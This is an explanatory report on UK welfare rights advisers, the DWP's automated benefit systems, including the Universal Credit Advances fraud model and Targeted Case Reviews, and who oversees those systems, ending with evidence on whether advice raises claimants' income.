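# Welfare Rights Advisers as a Model for Independent Auditing of Automated Benefit Systems

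## What do welfare rights advisers do, and what would it mean to copy them?

Welfare rights advisers help people in the United Kingdom claim social security benefits and challenge decisions about them. Most are not lawyers. They work for councils, charities, law centres and housing associations, usually charge the claimant nothing, and have no part in the decisions they dispute. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) makes most of those decisions, partly with software. One kind of program applies the benefit rules to a person's data to calculate payments, as with Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age. Another kind, a fraud-scoring model, estimates how likely a claim is to be fraudulent or wrong and selects claims for staff to check.

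A welfare rights adviser can help a claimant who disagrees with a benefit decision, but no established service helps claimants test the software behind it. Such a service could be modelled on theirs, but whether that is sensible depends a good deal on how advisers work, which is easiest to see by following a claim.

### One claim, from benefit check to Upper Tribunal

The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that campaigns on poverty and supports advisers, teaches appeal writing with an invented but ordinary case. The claimant survived a motorway crash in 2020 and now has constant hip and pelvic pain, flashbacks and panic attacks. On 20 July 2025 the claimant applies for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit for people with long-term illness or disability. CPAG's example begins at the appeal, so the account here of an adviser's earlier work draws on advice services' own descriptions.

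An adviser normally starts with a benefit check, going through the household's circumstances to work out everything it could claim. Dundee Citizens Advice Bureau's *Welfare rights* page lists this first, ahead of help with claiming, challenges to decisions and representation at hearings. If PIP looks possible, the adviser next helps with the form. PIP awards points for how far someone can manage set activities, and the law describes each level of difficulty in a "descriptor". If a claimant writes that they can walk to the shop, the adviser asks how far it is, how often they stop and what happens the next day, because the law counts people as able to do something only if they can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, repeatedly and in a reasonable time. A free clinic run by Queen Mary University of London sets aside 90 minutes for the form alone.

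On 10 February 2026 the DWP awards CPAG's claimant the standard rate for mobility. It gives 8 points because it accepts that the claimant can walk more than 20 metres but no more than 50, and no points for difficulty with journeys. The claimant had told the assessor about driving, and the assessor's report recorded good eye contact, no agitation and no rocking. The claimant says they cannot follow an unfamiliar route without another person, which would add 10 points and bring the higher rate.

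Claimants cannot go straight to a tribunal. They must first ask for mandatory reconsideration, normally within a month, and the same office that made the decision reviews it, according to the government's guide, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*. The adviser's letter at this stage answers each of the DWP's reasons with evidence. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform organisation JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council, found that 81% of the 965,260 PIP requests from 2013 to September 2020 left the award unchanged. The report recommended abolishing the stage, which still exists.

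The claimant then has a month to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. Advicenow's *Boost your knowledge, confidence and skills to challenge an unfair PIP decision* describes the panel in PIP cases as a judge and two experts who do not work for the DWP. The DWP sends its response with a bundle of documents. CPAG tells advisers to check which law the DWP relied on, which facts it took from which evidence, and what it left out. If the DWP seems to hold a relevant document that is missing from the bundle, the adviser can ask the tribunal to order the DWP to produce it. The adviser then writes a submission, ideally two or three sides of A4 with page references. In the worked case, the adviser explains that the claimant rarely drives and never drives alone to unfamiliar places, and cites the partner's letter confirming this. The adviser adds that the claimant took extra medication to get to the assessment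 and tried hard to hide their distress.

An adviser's help at a tribunal has limits. CPAG warns that in a dispute about disability the tribunal will probably give more weight to the claimant's first-hand account than to an adviser's report of it, so a good submission often includes a signed statement from the claimant. A named representative also has duties to the tribunal, which expects them to co-operate and help it deal with the case fairly. Lancashire County Council's *Benefit challenges and appeals* page tells claimants that workload or a clash of dates often prevents its advisers from attending, and that the council can instead prepare them a few days beforehand.

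Tribunal cases that ended in April to June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average, according to the official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). At that pace, an appeal lodged in mid-April 2026 would finish around the end of December, about 17 months after the claim.

If the claimant loses, the Upper Tribunal will hear a further appeal only on a legal error. If the First-tier Tribunal had dismissed the case in a line, saying that it preferred the assessor's report because the assessor was a trained expert, the adviser would have a point to argue, because existing caselaw forbids such formulaic reasoning. If the panel had weighed the psychiatrist's letter properly and not been persuaded, there would probably be no legal error to argue. Few cases get this far, but they matter to other people because the DWP and the lower tribunals must follow what the Upper Tribunal decides on the law, whereas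 a First-tier decision isn't binding in any other case.

### Who employs advisers and who supports them

Welfare rights advisers work for several kinds of organisation. CPAG's *Independent advice and representation* directs claimants to Citizens Advice, law centres, the welfare rights services of councils and housing associations, and groups for pensioners, unemployed people and disabled people. Arrangements also differ among councils. Glasgow City Council's *What help can I get from the Welfare Rights Team?* describes officers based in local social work offices and a central unit for training, debt advice and tribunal representation. Lawyers do little of the everyday work, and they have done less since Parliament took most benefits advice out of legal aid in 2013. New legal aid advice cases on benefits fell from 82,554 in 2012–13 to 163 the year after. Demand for advice exceeds supply, and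 Advicenow, which publishes self-help guides, tells readers that most people find it hard to get any help with an appeal.

Nobody could do this job from memory. CPAG's *Welfare Benefits Handbook, 2026/27* has more than 20 authors and over 1,600 pages, with references to the legislation and caselaw, and costs £84.50. CPAG has also published a bulletin for advisers since 1974 and sells training courses, and the rightsnet website has a forum where advisers compare cases. Some organisations exist only to support advisers, such as the Welfare Benefits Unit in York, which trains them and does not advise the public.

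When the handbook doesn't answer a question, an adviser can call CPAG's advice line, which is open four hours a day on weekdays in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The line doesn't take calls from the public, or from advisers who charge unless they are regulated solicitors or law firms. It handled 7,513 cases in one year, according to a fundraising page on Big Give. CPAG also runs a project for advisers taking cases to the Upper Tribunal and another that supplies template letters threatening judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. CPAG itself brings a few test cases each year, choosing those that could improve the lives of families in poverty. A volunteer in a small town with a difficult case can therefore reach people who litigate on the same point in two or three calls.

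### How the work began

Social workers and researchers founded CPAG in 1965 to lobby for higher family allowances, not to give advice. *The Child Poverty Action Group 1965 to 2015* (Thane and Davidson, 2016) describes how CPAG's secretary, Tony Lynes, began to receive letters asking for help with benefits and then assisted with appeals. Local branches wanted to do the same. The Manchester branch held the first welfare rights stalls in July 1968, York followed, and Islington later ran one from a converted pram.

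For several years, these volunteers contested decisions made under a rulebook they could not read, a problem that people worried about algorithms will recognise. The detailed rules, including those on discretionary payments, were in a manual called the "A Code", which the Official Secrets Act covered. Neither claimants nor social workers could see it, and CPAG made its contents public only in 1971, after a leak.

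In 1970 CPAG opened the Citizens' Rights Office, which ran courses for social workers and supported appeals, for which no legal aid was available. Its solicitor, Henry Hodge, developed its test-case strategy. *The Child Poverty Action Group in the 1970s and 1980s* (Thane and Davidson, 2016) collects the memories of people who were there, some of whom had little formal training. Ruth Lister, who wrote the first national handbook, then about 20 pages long, had no legal training. A chartered accountant chaired the Colchester branch and is said to have won every appeal he went to.

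The office also used its cases as evidence for national campaigns from the start. Lister drew on them for a pamphlet on the "wage stop", a rule that limited some families' benefit to what the earner had previously been paid. The authorities announced the end of the rule in 1975. The casework does not deserve all the credit, since other benefits had already cut the number of families affected from 35,600 to 6,000 in five years.

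Councils became involved in welfare rights advice through Lynes, who left CPAG and by 1969 was advising claimants and representing them at tribunals for Oxfordshire's children's department. The post lapsed when he left in 1971. Manchester set up the first council service called "welfare rights" in 1972. When an MP asked ministers to commend it to other councils, Sir Keith Joseph replied that staffing was for councils to decide (Hansard, 1972). Several councils copied it anyway. Geoff Fimister, in *NAWRA*, recalls the first national meeting of council officers in January 1975 and a dispute in 1992 over turning that network into the more formal National Association of Welfare Rights Advisers. Some members feared that "professionalisation" would damage their credibility with claimants.

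Fimister, who became Newcastle's first welfare rights officer in 1974, used to think that social workers could do this work themselves, but he has changed his mind. Writing for the Social Work History Network (2025), he reports asking about 20 experienced advisers, mostly from councils, whether this was still realistic. All 13 who replied said it was not, and the growing complexity of the system was among their reasons. Specialists have had to take over a job that enthusiasts once did from a market stall, and automated systems seem likely to make the work even more specialised.

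### Contesting a decision and auditing a system

A shopper who pays £1.80 for milk marked at £1.50 can take the receipt to the service desk and get 30p back. The refund settles that complaint, but it doesn't show whether the till overcharged everyone else who bought milk that day, or undercharged for bread, since people rarely complain about paying too little. An inspector would scan a sample of goods at several tills, compare each price with the shelf price and count the errors in both directions. The service desk worker is somewhere between the shopper and the inspector, because they see a fifth milk receipt before lunch and suspect an error in the price file.

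Benefit appeals work like the refund. The First-tier Tribunal decides what one person should have received, and it can do that without finding out why the DWP got it wrong. An audit checks how the whole system behaves, including towards people who never complained. If a fraud-scoring model selects a claim, staff find nothing wrong and payment continues, there may be no decision to appeal, even if the model selects people like that claimant far too often.

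Appeal results are therefore a poor guide to the system's error rate. In April to June 2026 the tribunal changed the decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of the cases it decided at a hearing, and in 67% of those about PIP. These high figures suggest that something is wrong, but claimants appealed against only 379,630, or about 9%, of the 4.2 million initial PIP decisions the DWP made between 2013 and September 2020. Those appeals were not a random sample, because some claimants with good cases gave up before appealing and those with hopeless ones presumably appealed less often. We therefore can't use the appeal results to infer the share of wrong decisions among the other 91%.

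Welfare rights advisers collect and compare records of individual cases. This casework evidence can show that a fault recurs and sometimes what causes it, but not how common it is, because advisers meet only the people who come to them. JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council made a similar distinction between individual errors, which the DWP accepted should not have happened, and the "systemic, repeated errors" that went on. They called for changes to appeals, an independent reviewer or regulator, and published information on the use of automation.

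Some advisers have already taken a step towards auditing. For its *Targeted Case Review* project, the Welfare Benefits Unit worked with researchers at York Law School for two years on a single DWP process, the mass checking of Universal Credit claims, and published the results in September 2026. The project studied how a whole process treats people, which is still some way from testing the software behind such a process.

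### Five features that might be copied

A service for testing and contesting benefit software could copy five things from welfare rights advice. All five already exist there, but the claim that they would work for software is mostly inference.

1. The help is free. Somebody living on benefits will not hire a statistician to dispute a few pounds a week, so a service that charged would miss nearly everyone it was for. Somebody else then has to pay, and who that is affects everything below.

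2. The adviser is on the claimant's side. They act with the claimant's consent and put the claimant's case, within the limits the tribunal sets. This is the feature that fits auditing least comfortably. An auditor who finds that a model treats people fairly ought to publish the finding, and a claimant who came for help may reasonably feel let down.

3. The adviser is independent of whoever made the decision, as mandatory reconsideration is not. In practice this is a matter of degree. Council advisers sometimes take up benefits that their own employer runs, and Fimister remembers suspicion and even resentment from other departments in Newcastle's early years.

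4. Expertise does not belong to one profession. Handbooks, courses and an advice line let people without law degrees argue law successfully. Statistics might go the same way, with lay-accessible tools doing for a fraud-scoring model what the handbook does for the regulations, but the analogy is not secure. An adviser can at least read the regulations, and a fraud model is more like the A Code before the leak.

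5. Casework evidence passes upward. Notes from calls to CPAG's advice line go into a database that supports its policy work, and a promising case can become a test case. Of the five, this comes closest to auditing, because it is the only one that reaches beyond the person being helped. It also depends on front-line advisers noticing that software was involved in the first place, which a decision letter may give them no reason to suspect.

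## How do automated systems score and decide benefit claims, and who checks them now?

Software can affect a Universal Credit claim in three main ways. Rule automation calculates the payment, and it is the only one of the three that settles what a claimant receives without a member of staff making a decision. A fraud-scoring model selects claims for staff to check because they resemble past claims that turned out to be fraudulent or wrong. Data matching selects claims for staff to check when records from different sources disagree. The DWP can withhold money during these checks.

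### Working out the monthly payment

The DWP pays Universal Credit to households after assessing each month's earnings. Employers report wages to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), when they pay them, and HMRC passes the reports to the DWP, so most employees have nothing to fill in. The DWP's software adds up the amounts that the household qualifies for, reduces the total as earnings rise and takes off any debts that the DWP is recovering. Almost half of recipients have a deduction for debt (Institute for Government, 2026), so claimants often receive less than the rate they looked up online.

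Staff do not normally look at this calculation before the money goes out. They decide some of the facts it uses, such as whether two people live together as a couple, and the program applies their answers each month until somebody changes them. Suppose a claimant's payment falls by £200 in a month when their wages stayed the same. The employer may have reported the wages late, a member of staff may have recorded a partner who has since moved out, or the program may treat the pay date in a way that the regulations do not support. The claimant sees the same lower figure whatever the cause. An adviser can usually make some progress towards finding the cause by comparing payslips with the earnings on the statement, because the regulations are public and the program should give the same result for the same inputs.

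The DWP's automated systems are not fully joined up. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, found in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that staff cannot see everything the department holds about a claimant at one time. The DWP estimated that it overpaid £73 million in 2024–25 because it had failed to count income from other benefits.

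### Comparing records, including bank accounts

A DWP unit called the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service has been writing new data matching rules since 2020. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, says the matching systems highlight discrepancies between the DWP's data and data from other government agencies. Staff then follow up the discrepancies, sometimes with a scripted or in-depth interview, and decide whether anything is wrong with the claim.

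When data matching picks out a claim, there may often be an innocent explanation. On a visit to a service centre, the NAO's auditors saw that staff could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to match records for the same person. A matching rule that relied on addresses would presumably pick out some people because of how someone had typed their address. Owen Stevens of CPAG notes in a 2024 article for advisers, *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, that data matching in benefit fraud work has caused hardship before.

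The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 extends matching to bank accounts. Previously, the DWP could require information from a bank only where it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The new power, "eligibility verification", allows it to require banks and other financial institutions to help check entitlement to certain benefits without that suspicion. The bank itself looks for accounts that meet an indicator of possible ineligibility, such as savings above the benefit's limit, and sends back enough to identify the account, its holder and the indicator. A match is only a sign that a payment may be wrong, and the DWP would still have to find out whether, for instance, the account holder is looking after a relative's money.

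The DWP valued this measure at £2 billion over ten years, against £13.8 million for the wider information-gathering powers in the same legislation. The NAO, writing while the Act was still a Bill, listed as safeguards that the government must issue a code of practice and appoint an independent person to review how the power works. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, welcomed tighter limits on what banks may share than in an earlier Bill, which fell in 2024, but wanted clearer guidance that banks should pass on only the minimum necessary. As the NAO describes it, the independent reviewer would look at the power as a whole, so a claimant whose account produced a false match would still have to sort it out with the DWP.

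### Scoring requests for an advance

New claimants wait five weeks for their first Universal Credit payment. Anyone who cannot manage that long can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the estimated first payment. In 2024–25 the DWP made 1.4 million of these loans, worth £0.8 billion in total, or roughly £570 each.

Advances attracted fraud on a large scale after the DWP moved applications online. The NAO reported in 2020 that the DWP had received about 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months. As part of its response, the DWP has used the Universal Credit Advances model since May 2022. It has described the model in a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), and in a public record with the same title, published that December.

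The model is a supervised binary classifier, which the DWP trained on past requests with known outcomes to sort new requests into high risk and the rest. When someone asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system sends the model data from the claim, and the model returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. Age is the only input that is a protected characteristic under equality law, according to the NAO, and it is included because it can affect the size of the advance. If the probability passes a threshold, the system refers the request to a caseworker and pauses the payment.

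The DWP mixes a random control sample of requests into these referrals, and caseworkers review them in the same way as the high-risk ones. This guards against caseworkers assuming that everyone in the queue is suspicious. It also lets the department compare how often caseworkers refuse the model's referrals with how often they refuse the random ones. On 2024–25 figures, the DWP says the model is about three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than the control sample.

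That ratio means little to a claimant without the correct-referral rate, which is the share of referred requests that caseworkers then refuse. Suppose caseworkers refuse 2 in every 100 random requests and 6 in every 100 that the model picked. The model is then three times as good as random selection, but 94 of its 100 referrals are genuine claimants who had to wait. If the figures were 20 and 60, the ratio would be the same, but only 40 genuine claimants would have had to wait. The correct-referral rate is also only as reliable as the caseworkers' decisions, and some of their refusals will be mistakes.

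The caseworker does not see the score and does not know that a model made the referral. This is a sensible precaution against caseworkers deferring to the model, but it means they can't tell claimants or their representatives that a model was involved. The DWP tells claimants in its privacy policy that it may use artificial intelligence on their data to prevent fraud, but that notice applies to everybody and gives no information about a particular request.

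The caseworker reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. Claimants may have to supply more evidence in the meantime. The median delay for requests that caseworkers approved was one day longer than for those approved automatically. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and a week's delay matters a good deal to someone who has asked for a loan to buy food. A claimant who is refused can ask again, and the refusal does not decide the underlying Universal Credit claim. According to the DWP's record, claimants can appeal the decision in the standard way, with no separate process for the model.

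The results of caseworkers' reviews then go back into the model. It learns to find more of the kinds of fraud they catch, but if they wrongly refuse a certain kind of claimant, it can learn that pattern too. The NAO notes that the DWP has to keep updating its assessment of fairness as the data change.

Counsel also describes another DWP scoring tool, the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative, which gives a risk score to every recipient of that benefit and flags some. Yet a minister, in a July 2025 answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025), called the Advances model the only machine learning model in live service at scale, presumably because the DWP doesn't count the Housing Benefit tool as machine learning. The minister also said the department does not use the term "algorithmic fraud detection tool", so anyone asking the DWP about its software has to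 word the question carefully.

### The DWP's case for the model

The DWP's first argument is that it has a duty to protect public money, so it cannot ignore people who set out to steal from it. It could make every claimant prove every relevant fact before receiving an advance, and it used to require them all to attend a face-to-face appointment for this purpose. But that adds a step for everyone, most of them honest, when they are short of money. A model that directs checks at the riskiest requests lets the rest go through. If the threefold figure is right, it also finds the same amount of fraud with about a third of the checks that random selection would need.

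The DWP says that a person makes every decision, that the reviewer doesn't know the score, that it tests for unfairness, and that the typical delay is a day.

The DWP also has an answer to the complaint that the model unfairly singles out certain groups. Fraudsters lie about who they are, so if a gang invents hundreds of claims by single people in their twenties, the model will rate real single people in their twenties as riskier even though they are no less honest. The DWP therefore accepts a higher referral rate for a group if referrals from that group are also more likely to be correct. This is a reasonable test, but the DWP's own figures showed that the model failed it for older claimants and people who are not UK nationals, who were referred too often. The department announced that it would retrain the model, but concluded that using it was still reasonable and proportionate.

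The DWP says that publishing details of the model would help people defraud the department. That is plausible for the exact inputs and the threshold, but less so for the number of people the model refers, which the DWP also leaves out of its public record.

The financial evidence is the weakest part of the case for the model. In its fairness assessment, the DWP says the model helped to more than halve estimated advances fraud. Sir Peter Schofield (2025), the department's most senior civil servant, gave figures for a rough check in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs. The 2020 estimate was £100 million to £150 million over 18 months. The DWP estimated £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22, using a wider definition, and between zero and £60 million for 2024–25. Much of the fall therefore probably happened before May 2022. Schofield wrote that the model had directly saved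 less than £5.0 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after it flagged them.

That comes to around £700 for each rejected request. Sam Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, an article for Civil Service World, calculated that the rejections amount to less than 0.2% of advances a year. Nobody outside the department can compare the saving with the cost, and it seems nobody inside can either, since the DWP has no estimate that separates the model from its other spending on data analytics. Schofield replies that improved controls as a whole have indirectly prevented much more fraud. That may well be right, but it supports the controls as a package and gives little idea of what would happen without the model.

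Schofield also wrote that the DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure advances fraud, and infers the level from its wider statistics. This is a little surprising, because the department already reviews a random control sample of the same requests. An auditor could ask whether that sample is too small or too uneven to measure fraud.

On 10 July 2026 the DWP's permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). Trendall had reported in April that the DWP would use such an assessment to explain how it had retrained the model. The threefold figure, the savings and the fairness results all describe earlier periods, so an adviser who wants to know how the model behaves now should start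 with the letter.

### Targeted Case Reviews

The Advances model covers only new claimants who ask for a loan. Targeted Case Reviews, which cover people already on Universal Credit, began in February 2022 with seven staff at one site. By 2024–25 the programme had the equivalent of about 6,000 full-time agents, many of them working for the contractor TP, formerly Teleperformance.

Software selects the claims, mostly using rules that the DWP derives by analysing data for behaviour or circumstances associated with error. The department adds some claims at random to detect any new kinds of error. When Stevens wrote about the programme in 2024, the DWP could choose only claimants who had received the benefit for at least six months.

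Once a claim is selected, people carry out the review. An agent first checks whether the claim is in scope and whether the claimant has complex needs, and may phone ahead if there are concerns about their welfare. The agent then asks for evidence through the claimant's online journal. The claimant has two weeks to send it, mostly digitally, and the DWP can suspend payment if they miss the deadline. A telephone interview follows. Finally, the agent closes the review, arranges to correct an underpayment or overpayment, or passes the case to the counter-fraud team. TP's agents can't decide entitlement, so they hand cases that need such a decision to DWP staff. The Welfare Benefits Unit now offers a video and a downloadable guide that advisers can give to clients facing a review.

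Most people who go through a Targeted Case Review have a correct claim. In *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), the DWP reported 1,149,940 reviews by the end of March 2025. Agents had found something incorrect in 243,600 of them, or 21%, including cases where the claimant was receiving too little. The other 906,000 or so claimants had to produce documents and answer questions about a correct claim.

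The programme's hit rate fell from 32% in its first year to 20% in 2024–25. The DWP found errors in 24% of the claims it sampled at random for its annual fraud statistics that year, so choosing claims by rule appears to have done slightly worse than choosing them at random. The department replies that the two exercises aren't comparable, because the statistics count errors as small as 10p while the reviews look for bigger ones. Its October 2024 equality analysis put the gain from targeting at about 12 percentage points, but that figure is hard to rely on without the comparison behind it.

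The financial case for the reviews is stronger than for the Advances model. The DWP spent about £358 million on them over three years and estimates that they saved £581 million in that time, with further savings in later years. Part of the estimated saving depends on an assumption about how long each error would have lasted undetected.

These sums leave out the burden a review places on the claimant. Organisations that spoke to the NAO questioned whether the DWP needed all the information it asked for, and whether vulnerable people could cope with the process. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reported in December on a woman who had been through repeated reviews although, by her account, the DWP knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. One case can't show how common this is, but it does raise the question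 of whether anything in the selection rules stops the same person being selected repeatedly. An adviser with only one client's papers can't answer that question.

In 2024 Stevens reported that the DWP intended to use machine learning to choose cases in this programme too, but did not seem to be doing so yet. By October 2025 the NAO had counted four models in development. Three looked for undeclared self-employed earnings, savings or partners, and the fourth would help detect and correct errors in Universal Credit claims. International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the DWP was testing a model to identify claims for review. The department says staff will make all decisions, while researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. It may be the fourth model the NAO counted, though that is a guess.

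The change could matter to anyone trying to contest a review. The NAO describes the existing selection rules as simple business rules, so the DWP could in principle explain in a sentence why the system chose a claim, which is harder to do with a score from a trained model.

A month before that report, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion the DWP had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no referral figures.

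The statement can be accurate because of the word "directly". The Advances model sends a request to a caseworker for review, and a model for Targeted Case Reviews would send a claim to a review agent. An investigation follows only if that person suspects fraud. But an MP or adviser who read the answer quickly would wrongly conclude that models have no part in deciding who comes under suspicion. The DWP must also hold some of the figures that Spencer wanted, at least for advances, since it had analysed referrals by age group the year before. A question about referrals for "review" of any kind would have been harder to sidestep.

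### Who checks the systems

The DWP tests its own model. Parliament has the NAO and the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who question officials about spending. The Information Commissioner oversees data protection and freedom of information, and government departments must publish records of the algorithms they use. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights that citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein kept in the UK after Brexit.

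| Check | What it can see | What a claimant can do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| DWP fairness assessment | Claim data, model scores and review outcomes | Read results for groups, which cannot show whether one referral was wrong |
| National Audit Office | Internal documents, officials and sites | Quote its reports; it audits departments and does not settle claims |
| Public Accounts Committee | What officials tell it, sometimes in private | Quote the letters and reports it publishes |
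| Information Commissioner | How the DWP handles personal data and information requests | Complain about their own data or a refused request |
| Published algorithm record | Whatever the department leaves in | Cite it, with no way to contest the gaps |
| Independent Monitoring Authority | Classified data, during a site visit | Report a concern and read the conclusion |

The DWP has the best data for checking its systems but is the least independent checker. It ran a fairness analysis in early 2024 but did not publish the results because it thought this would weaken the model. In its annual report, it said only that they raised no "immediate concerns". It first published a detailed assessment in July 2025, but could test only one of the nine protected characteristics, age, because too few high-risk claimants had answered the optional equality questions to test others, such as race or disability.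 Amnesty International told MPs that the DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

MPs helped get that assessment published, and campaigners had also pressed for it. In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee recommended that the DWP share its 2024 results. The department did so in a private briefing in June and published the new analysis in July. In October the NAO published the DWP's estimate that the model had saved £4.4 million. The committee's hearing in December led to Schofield's letter, which added the number of requests that staff had rejected. These disclosures were not aimed at individual claimants, but they gave outsiders most of the numbers they now use to criticise the model.

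The NAO is independent of government and can inspect the DWP's work from the inside. Its staff watched the review process and examined internal documents. However, it relied on the DWP's own analysis of the Advances model's fairness, and its 2025 report did not cover underpayments, which matter most to many claimants. In October 2026 it published *DWP's approach to innovation*, which used six examples from across the department and concluded that the DWP had many of the building blocks for innovation but could apply good practice more consistently. These are value-for-money audits, so an auditor could approve a system that pays for itself without addressing the concerns of a person it treated badly.

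Freedom of information requests have produced some of the most specific criticism, though slowly. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that the model scores almost a million advance claims a year. It bases its findings of bias on internal DWP documents it obtained. It also says the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Such a case takes too long to help someone who needs an advance that week.

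The published records were supposed to reduce the need for such fights. The government made them mandatory for departments in February 2024, through guidance rather than law. The DWP's record for the Advances model appeared 22 months later with 17 fields withheld, including the model's architecture, training data, name and version. The department relied on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for preventing and detecting crime. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that someone refused information under that exemption can complain and seek enforcement. There is no such route for the records, so departments risk "marking their own homework".

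The IMA had more inside access than anyone else who has reported on the model's treatment of nationality. It had heard concerns that the model might discriminate against certain nationalities, and the DWP agreed to show it classified information, including on a site visit. In August 2026 it closed the matter with no further action. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it reported that it was satisfied that "nationality, or similar" is not a risk factor in the model and that the citizens the IMA protects face no increased risk of disadvantage, but it could not publish the evidence.

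The decision deserves some weight because an outside body looked at material that nobody else outside government seems to have described. But leaving nationality out of a model doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The DWP does not publish the inputs, but a hypothetical model that used the length of someone's address history would tend to pick out recent arrivals without recording where they came from. The DWP's 2025 assessment had found that non-UK nationals were more likely to be referred, with referrals no more likely to be correct. The IMA discussed that assessment with the department and may have seen newer figures that settled the point. The group the IMA covers is also narrower than all non-UK nationals, so both findings could be true.

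The IMA also drew reassurance from the DWP's own published record and from the NAO's work, which used fairness results supplied by the DWP. Some of the apparent agreement among overseers therefore rests on the DWP's own analysis. An adviser can cite the IMA's conclusion in a letter, but the decision contains nothing the adviser could test if the DWP disputes that a particular client was treated unfairly.

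## Does independent advice change what claimants receive?

Welfare rights advice brings some claimants money they would otherwise have missed. How much is harder to say, because most studies count what people gained after seeing an adviser without comparing it with what similar people gained on their own. The largest randomised trial included this comparison and found no clear difference in income or health between people who got advice and those who did not, although its income figures have serious weaknesses.

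### A trial of home visits

Howel, Moffatt and colleagues (2019), in *Does domiciliary welfare rights advice improve health-related quality of life*, approached 3,912 people aged 60 and over through 17 GP practices in poorer parts of North East England, and 755 agreed to take part. They randomly allocated 381 to a home visit from a welfare rights adviser and 374 to a control group that would get the same visit two years later. Advisers carried out a full benefit check, filled in the forms and kept helping until the person no longer needed them.

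Advisers saw 335 of the 381 people, and 84 (22% of the 381) gained something new. Fourteen of them gained only practical help, such as aids or adaptations for the home. The researchers had expected many more to gain, since 58% had done so in their pilot study. They had chosen GP practices by the poverty of the surrounding area, but the patients who volunteered were better off than expected.

The main outcome was a quality-of-life score from 0 to 57, which after two years averaged 42.9 in the advised group and 42.4 in the control group. The adjusted difference was 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 1.5. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 1.5 points, which they judged large enough to matter clinically, so an average effect of that size looks unlikely. The average is less informative about the people who gained. If 22% of a group benefit and everyone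 else stays the same, those who benefit have to improve by an average of almost 7 points to raise the group's average by 1.5.

A second comparison avoids this dilution. The researchers compared 55 people in the advised group who had won a financial benefit with 48 in the control group for whom advisers won one after the two years ended. Both groups qualified for help, but only the first had already been receiving the extra money. Their average quality-of-life scores were 39.2 and 39.7, respectively. After adjustment, the confidence interval was consistent with the money improving quality of life by at most 2 points.

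In interviews, people who had gained money described bigger changes. One 75-year-old, who had sometimes borrowed food from relatives, began receiving £139 a week and could buy more food. Many interviewees said they worried less. The trial had no separate measure of anxiety, so it may have missed the change they cared about most. The researchers did not recommend home visits as a way to improve older people's health, but concluded that councils and charities should keep providing the advice for its financial value.

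In the trial, the control group unexpectedly gained an average of £451 more in new benefits than the advised group. The confidence interval runs from £1,892 in the control group's favour to £991 in the advised group's favour, so a useful gain from advice remains possible. The control group was free to seek advice elsewhere, and more of its members than expected reported new benefits. However, the researchers did not know how long they had been receiving these benefits, so they assumed the same typical durations as in the advised group. The amounts people reported in interviews also differed considerably from those on the advisers' forms.

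The control group provides better evidence that advisers find money people are missing. After two years, advisers won a financial benefit for at least 48 of the 279 people still in that group, or 17%. If older people generally got what they were entitled to without a home visit, the advisers should have found little. Some of the 48 had probably become eligible only recently, as their health declined, so they may not all have been missing out for two years.

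The visits cost an average of £44 a person, including £17 for travel. Even a modest chance of finding an unclaimed benefit would be worth more than that to the claimant, but not to the Treasury, which pays for the benefit.

### Larger gains in studies without a comparison

Other studies report gains that look much more impressive. *A systematic review of the health, social and financial impacts* (Adams, White and colleagues, 2006) covers 55 studies of advice in healthcare settings, all but one from the UK. In the 28 with usable financial data, clients gained an average of £1,026 in the first year, with £194 in lump sums and £832 in continuing benefits. That was about 9% of average individual income at the time.

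Only seven of the 55 studies had a comparison group, and none of the seven measured money. Every financial figure was the total clients received after advice, including what they would have claimed anyway. This overstates the effect of advice, but the error is partly offset because many services reported their results while claims and appeals were still pending. Adams and colleagues warned that £1,026 was not a precise estimate of a typical gain, and the trial's control group is another reason to treat it as the amount clients received after advice rather than the amount they gained because of it.

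Later research has added similar figures. *Health economics of health justice partnerships* (Granger, Genn and Edwards, 2022) reviews nine economic studies of legal and welfare advice, several of which appear below beside the trial. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Service | People | Reported gain | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits, North East England, from 2012 | 755 | £451 less than controls, not clearly different from zero | Yes, randomised |
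| Advice in GP surgeries, Warrington, 2003–04 | 333 | Average of £1,041, including debts written off | No |
| Advice for people with cancer and their carers, 2009–10 | 1,174 | Median of £70.30 a week | No |
| Advice for pregnant women and young families, Glasgow, 2010–12 | 2,516 | Average of £3,404 | No |
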